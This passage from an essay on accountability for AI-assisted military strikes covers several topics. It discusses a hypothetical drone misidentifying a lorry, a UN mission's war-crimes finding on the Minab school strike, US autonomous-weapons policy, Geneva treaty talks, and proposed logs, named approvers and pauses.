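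Finally, states remain liable. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes a state responsible for everything members of its armed forces do, and requires it to pay compensation for violations where the case demands it. Nobody has to find a guilty individual first. In 1996 the United States, without admitting legal liability, agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians killed when the *Vincennes* shot down an airliner. Such payments matter to families, but they do not answer Sparrow's objection, which is about who deserves blame. They also depend on a government's willingness to pay.

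Together, the replies leave the responsibility gap much smaller than Sparrow thought. It remains only when everyone tested, warned and checked as they should have and the machine still killed the wrong people. Such a case is close to an ordinary accident, though an army that used these weapons very often would have many of them.

### Who answers for a timber lorry

Suppose the convoy in the coast example is two hours away, and the commander lets her drones attack without a communications link in one valley where satellite images show no buildings. One drone identifies a timber lorry as a launcher with a confidence of 0.97, attacks it and kills the driver and his two sons. Several people and organisations made decisions that affected this result.

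| | What they controlled | What would put them at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Data owner | Whether the map of the valley was current | Knowing about a new logging camp and leaving the old entry in place |
| Developer | The detector's training and its manual | Knowing that it confused loaded lorries with launchers and not warning anyone |
| Staff | The valley's boundary and the confidence threshold | Lowering the threshold from 0.99 to 0.95 without telling the commander |
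| Commander | Whether to allow attacks without a link | Not asking how the detector dealt with lorries, or ignoring the answer |
| Government | Testing, staffing and the rules | Buying the drones without a test on civilian vehicles |

The facts can move blame from one row to another. If the developer described the problem with lorries on the first page of the manual and the commander ignored the warning, she bears much of the blame. If the developer hid the problem even though she had asked, she may bear none. The staff's change to the threshold would matter a great deal, because at 0.99 the drone would not have attacked. With an honest manual, sensible settings and good tests, the deaths might be nobody's fault, but the government should still compensate the family.

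Those involved also face different consequences. The commander and her staff could face a court-martial, the developer could lose a contract or be sued, and the government could owe compensation. A minister who bought untested drones may risk only losing an election.

Published accounts of the Minab strike point to a combination of unconnected databases, poor reviews, ignored warnings and cuts to the civilian-harm teams. According to Hindustan Times, some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States was responsible, so the government's long public silence is a separate failure.

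### The UN mission's finding on Minab

On 17 September 2026 the UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran reported reasonable grounds to believe that the United States carried out the Minab strike and that the strike was a war crime. The mission reached the same conclusion about the strike on a sports centre in Lamerd, which US Central Command denies carrying out. UN investigators usually apply the "reasonable grounds to believe" standard, as the mission explained in an earlier report. This standard is lower than the proof beyond reasonable doubt required for a criminal conviction.

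The mission attributed the strike to the United States partly because no other party to the war has Tomahawks, and partly because of press reports about the Pentagon's preliminary inquiry. It also concluded that the school was the intended point of impact, citing survivors who said it was struck twice (MyJoyOnline's *UN experts find ‘reasonable grounds’ to believe US strikes killed 177 civilians*). That conclusion rules out a stray missile or damage from the attack on the base next door. The mission called the school clearly identifiable and found no sign of military use.

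The UN mission's main criticism concerns verification. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports the mission's finding that the United States had intelligence placing a senior Iranian commander at the site and did not adequately verify it. American officials gave a different account, in which planners listed the site as a naval facility because of an old database entry, though planners could have had both the intelligence and the entry. Either way, failing to check would breach the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target.

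Such a breach is not automatically a war crime. The mission concluded that this one was, because it found more than "mere negligence". In its view, the United States knew there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and acted recklessly. Judges at the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had already treated recklessness as enough for a war crime in the case of Stanislav Galić, the Bosnian Serb general who commanded the siege of Sarajevo.

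The finding on recklessness is hard for outsiders to assess because it depends on what particular people knew. The finding is strong if the reported warnings about old intelligence were specifically about the Minab site and a senior officer dismissed them. If the warnings were only about the target list in general, negligence is a more natural description.

The name of the crime is also a difficulty, because the mission called the strike indiscriminate yet found that the missiles hit exactly the building the Americans had aimed at. Supporters of the label can reply that aiming carefully at a building without checking what it is protects civilians no better than firing blindly. According to Al-Monitor (2026), the mission used a different label for Israel's June 2025 strike on Tehran's Evin prison, the crime of intentionally directing attacks against a civilian object. The difference would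 make sense if Israel knew it was attacking a prison and the Americans thought they were attacking a base.

Lawyers have criticised the UN fact-finding mission's reasoning. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have said more to make a convincing case. Opinio Juris published a more bluntly titled critique, *The Iran IIFFM’s Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026).

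The American government rejected the report. A White House spokeswoman, Anna Kelly, accused the Human Rights Council of "spouting unserious nonsense for decades" and said that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. The State Department said it gave the findings no credibility and noted that the United States had withdrawn from the council (Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*). Neither statement, as reported, explains how anyone verified the target. President Trump had said in June that "nobody" attacked the school on purpose. Even if that is true, it would not rule out a charge of recklessness.

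The UN mission's report does not bind the United States, and the mission cannot bring criminal cases, according to CNA's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026). Prosecutors may be able to use the mission's evidence one day.

### American policy on autonomous weapons

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It requires that autonomous weapons be designed to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each attack. The commander in the coast example could argue that she exercised her judgement when she set the area, the hours and the target classes. The weapons must also keep to a time and area consistent with her intentions, or else stop or request further instructions. Senior officials review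 most such weapons before development and again before the services field them.

The word "appropriate" gives the Pentagon flexibility, since a ship defending itself against missiles needs a different level of human judgement from drones searching hills. It also makes the rule hard to enforce, because almost any level can seem appropriate to the people who chose it.

On 5 June 2026 Trump ordered an update to the directive to reflect the rapid development of AI (Broadband Breakfast, *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). He gave the Pentagon 90 days, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, so the deadline was in early September. No new version seems to have appeared by early December, so the 2023 text apparently still applies. *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) lists accountability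 as one of the four pillars of Trump's policy. As summarised there, this pillar covers censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance, but does not mention who is responsible for a mistaken strike.

The Pentagon had already revised its targeting doctrine in April, without announcing it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that a new chapter foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and says future wars may require completely autonomous systems. The document also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but does not supply them. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That statement described current practice, so it does not necessarily contradict the chapter's account of future systems.

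Companies can try to add their own restrictions. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out using its AI in fully autonomous weapons, while Hegseth insisted on allowing every use the Pentagon considered lawful, and the dispute went to court. A contract can bind the Pentagon where a directive is vague, but its protection for civilians ends once the Pentagon switches to a supplier that sets fewer restrictions.

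### The Geneva negotiations

States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 members. In September 2026 they agreed a non-binding text amid a dispute over late changes. States were to take the next step at the treaty's review conference in November.

Before that conference, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding agreement (Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*). About 100 countries supported binding rules. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, and any one of the three could have blocked the proposal because decisions under the treaty require consensus. Russia's procedural objections also led to several formal meetings being cancelled, according to The News International's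 *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

After negotiating through the night, the conference agreed on 21 November to a compromise that gives a group of government experts two years to draw up an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but acknowledged its limits, since the UN secretary-general had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and pointed to an October vote in a UN committee, where 163 states had called for negotiations (Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026)).

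The ICRC wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably or target people, and to restrict the rest. The commander's drones might fall outside the prohibition because they target launchers rather than people, though every launcher has a crew. They would probably still face restrictions on where and how long they may search.

Governments that want a treaty on autonomous weapons could negotiate one without the states that oppose it, as they did for anti-personnel landmines in 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty, but it still changed the behaviour of many armies. An autonomous weapons treaty without those three would also have some value, though it would not bind some of the states most likely to use such weapons. A text agreed by consensus might include them but require little.

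### Why decision software falls outside these rules

None of these rules or proposals would have had much effect on the Minab strike. Directive 3000.09 covers weapons that select and engage targets without further action by an operator, and a 2025 draft from the Geneva talks used a similar definition. Maven does not fire anything, and people approved the target, so even a complete ban on autonomous weapons would not have changed whether the strike was lawful.

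The general laws of war cover strikes informed by software, because the duty to verify a target applies however an officer found it. But specific requirements for the software itself, such as tests, senior review and training for its users, are missing. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues that the Pentagon should update its definitions, and describes a lack of agreement even about what "autonomous weapons" means. A wider definition would help only if it covered software that shapes an attack before anyone launches it.

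Drawing the line at weapons makes sense because staffs also use weather forecasts, spreadsheets and search engines when they plan attacks, and nobody could follow a rule that covered every program. The House Armed Services Committee's defence bill for the 2027 financial year would cover only some of this software. It would extend the Pentagon's AI policy to systems that support or "materially influence" operational planning, target development, the choice of weapons and recommendations to attack. Lawyers could dispute what "materially" means, but the policy would clearly cover a program that puts a site on a target list.

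### Logs, named approvers, inquiries and pauses

Some practical measures could be adopted for both autonomous weapons and decision software without waiting for a treaty. The cheapest is a decision log. For each target, software could record the source and date of every piece of evidence, the version of the program, the options it displayed, any warnings, and who approved the attack and when. Investigators at Minab could have used such a log to find out quickly whether any warning named the site. In the lorry case, it would show who had lowered the threshold. A log cannot show whether an officer read what was on her screen, and it is of little use to the public if only the command under investigation can open it.

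Armed forces could also require one named person to approve each target and state what evidence they had checked. People tend to be more careful when they sign their own name, and investigators would know where to start. But an officer who has to approve 200 targets in a ten-hour shift has only three minutes for each. If one turns out to be a school, her signature makes it easy to blame her instead of the people who set the pace. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. Naming approvers is therefore fair only if they have the time, evidence and authority to refuse, and if the log also records who set their workload.

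Independent inquiries can examine that workload, as well as budgets and contracts. The Pentagon's investigator on Minab could question the staff, but the Pentagon decides whether anyone sees his report. The UN mission published its conclusions on Minab but had to rely on press reports for much of what happened inside American headquarters. Britain's board of inquiry into the loss of its Tornado came closer to what is needed, since it examined the technical and human causes and the Ministry of Defence published its findings the following year. That was easier because the dead were British airmen and allies had shot them down. For civilian deaths, the best arrangement would probably be an inspector with legal access to secret records and a deadline for a public summary.

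The most disputed measure is a required pause, which Brian Hudson proposes in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026). If there were credible evidence of grave civilian harm, the military would have to stop using the system involved for comparable missions until an independent review had examined its data and the approval process. The government would also have to explain publicly what part the system had played. Hudson borrows the idea from software companies, some of which stop releasing new features when a service has failed too often. The ICRC has likewise recommended retesting or suspending military AI systems when concerns emerge about their safety or legality.

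Of these measures, only a pause could prevent a second mistake with the same cause within days. It would also disrupt the campaign the most. Hudson puts the number of American strikes in Iran at 13,500. If one in 1,000 caused grave harm, the rule would trigger 13 or 14 pauses, or about 40 days in total at three days each. Commanders would object that the enemy could recover in that time, or fake evidence of a massacre to bring about a pause. Supporters could reply that after so many grave errors, commanders ought to stop and find out why. Someone other than the command that wants to keep attacking should judge which evidence is credible.

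The consequences of a suspension depend on which missions count as comparable. If the commander in the coast example had to ground all her drones after the attack on the lorry, the convoy would arrive without protection. If she had to suspend only attacks made without a radio link, the drones could keep searching the valley, and an operator could still approve attacks on launchers wherever the drones had radio contact.
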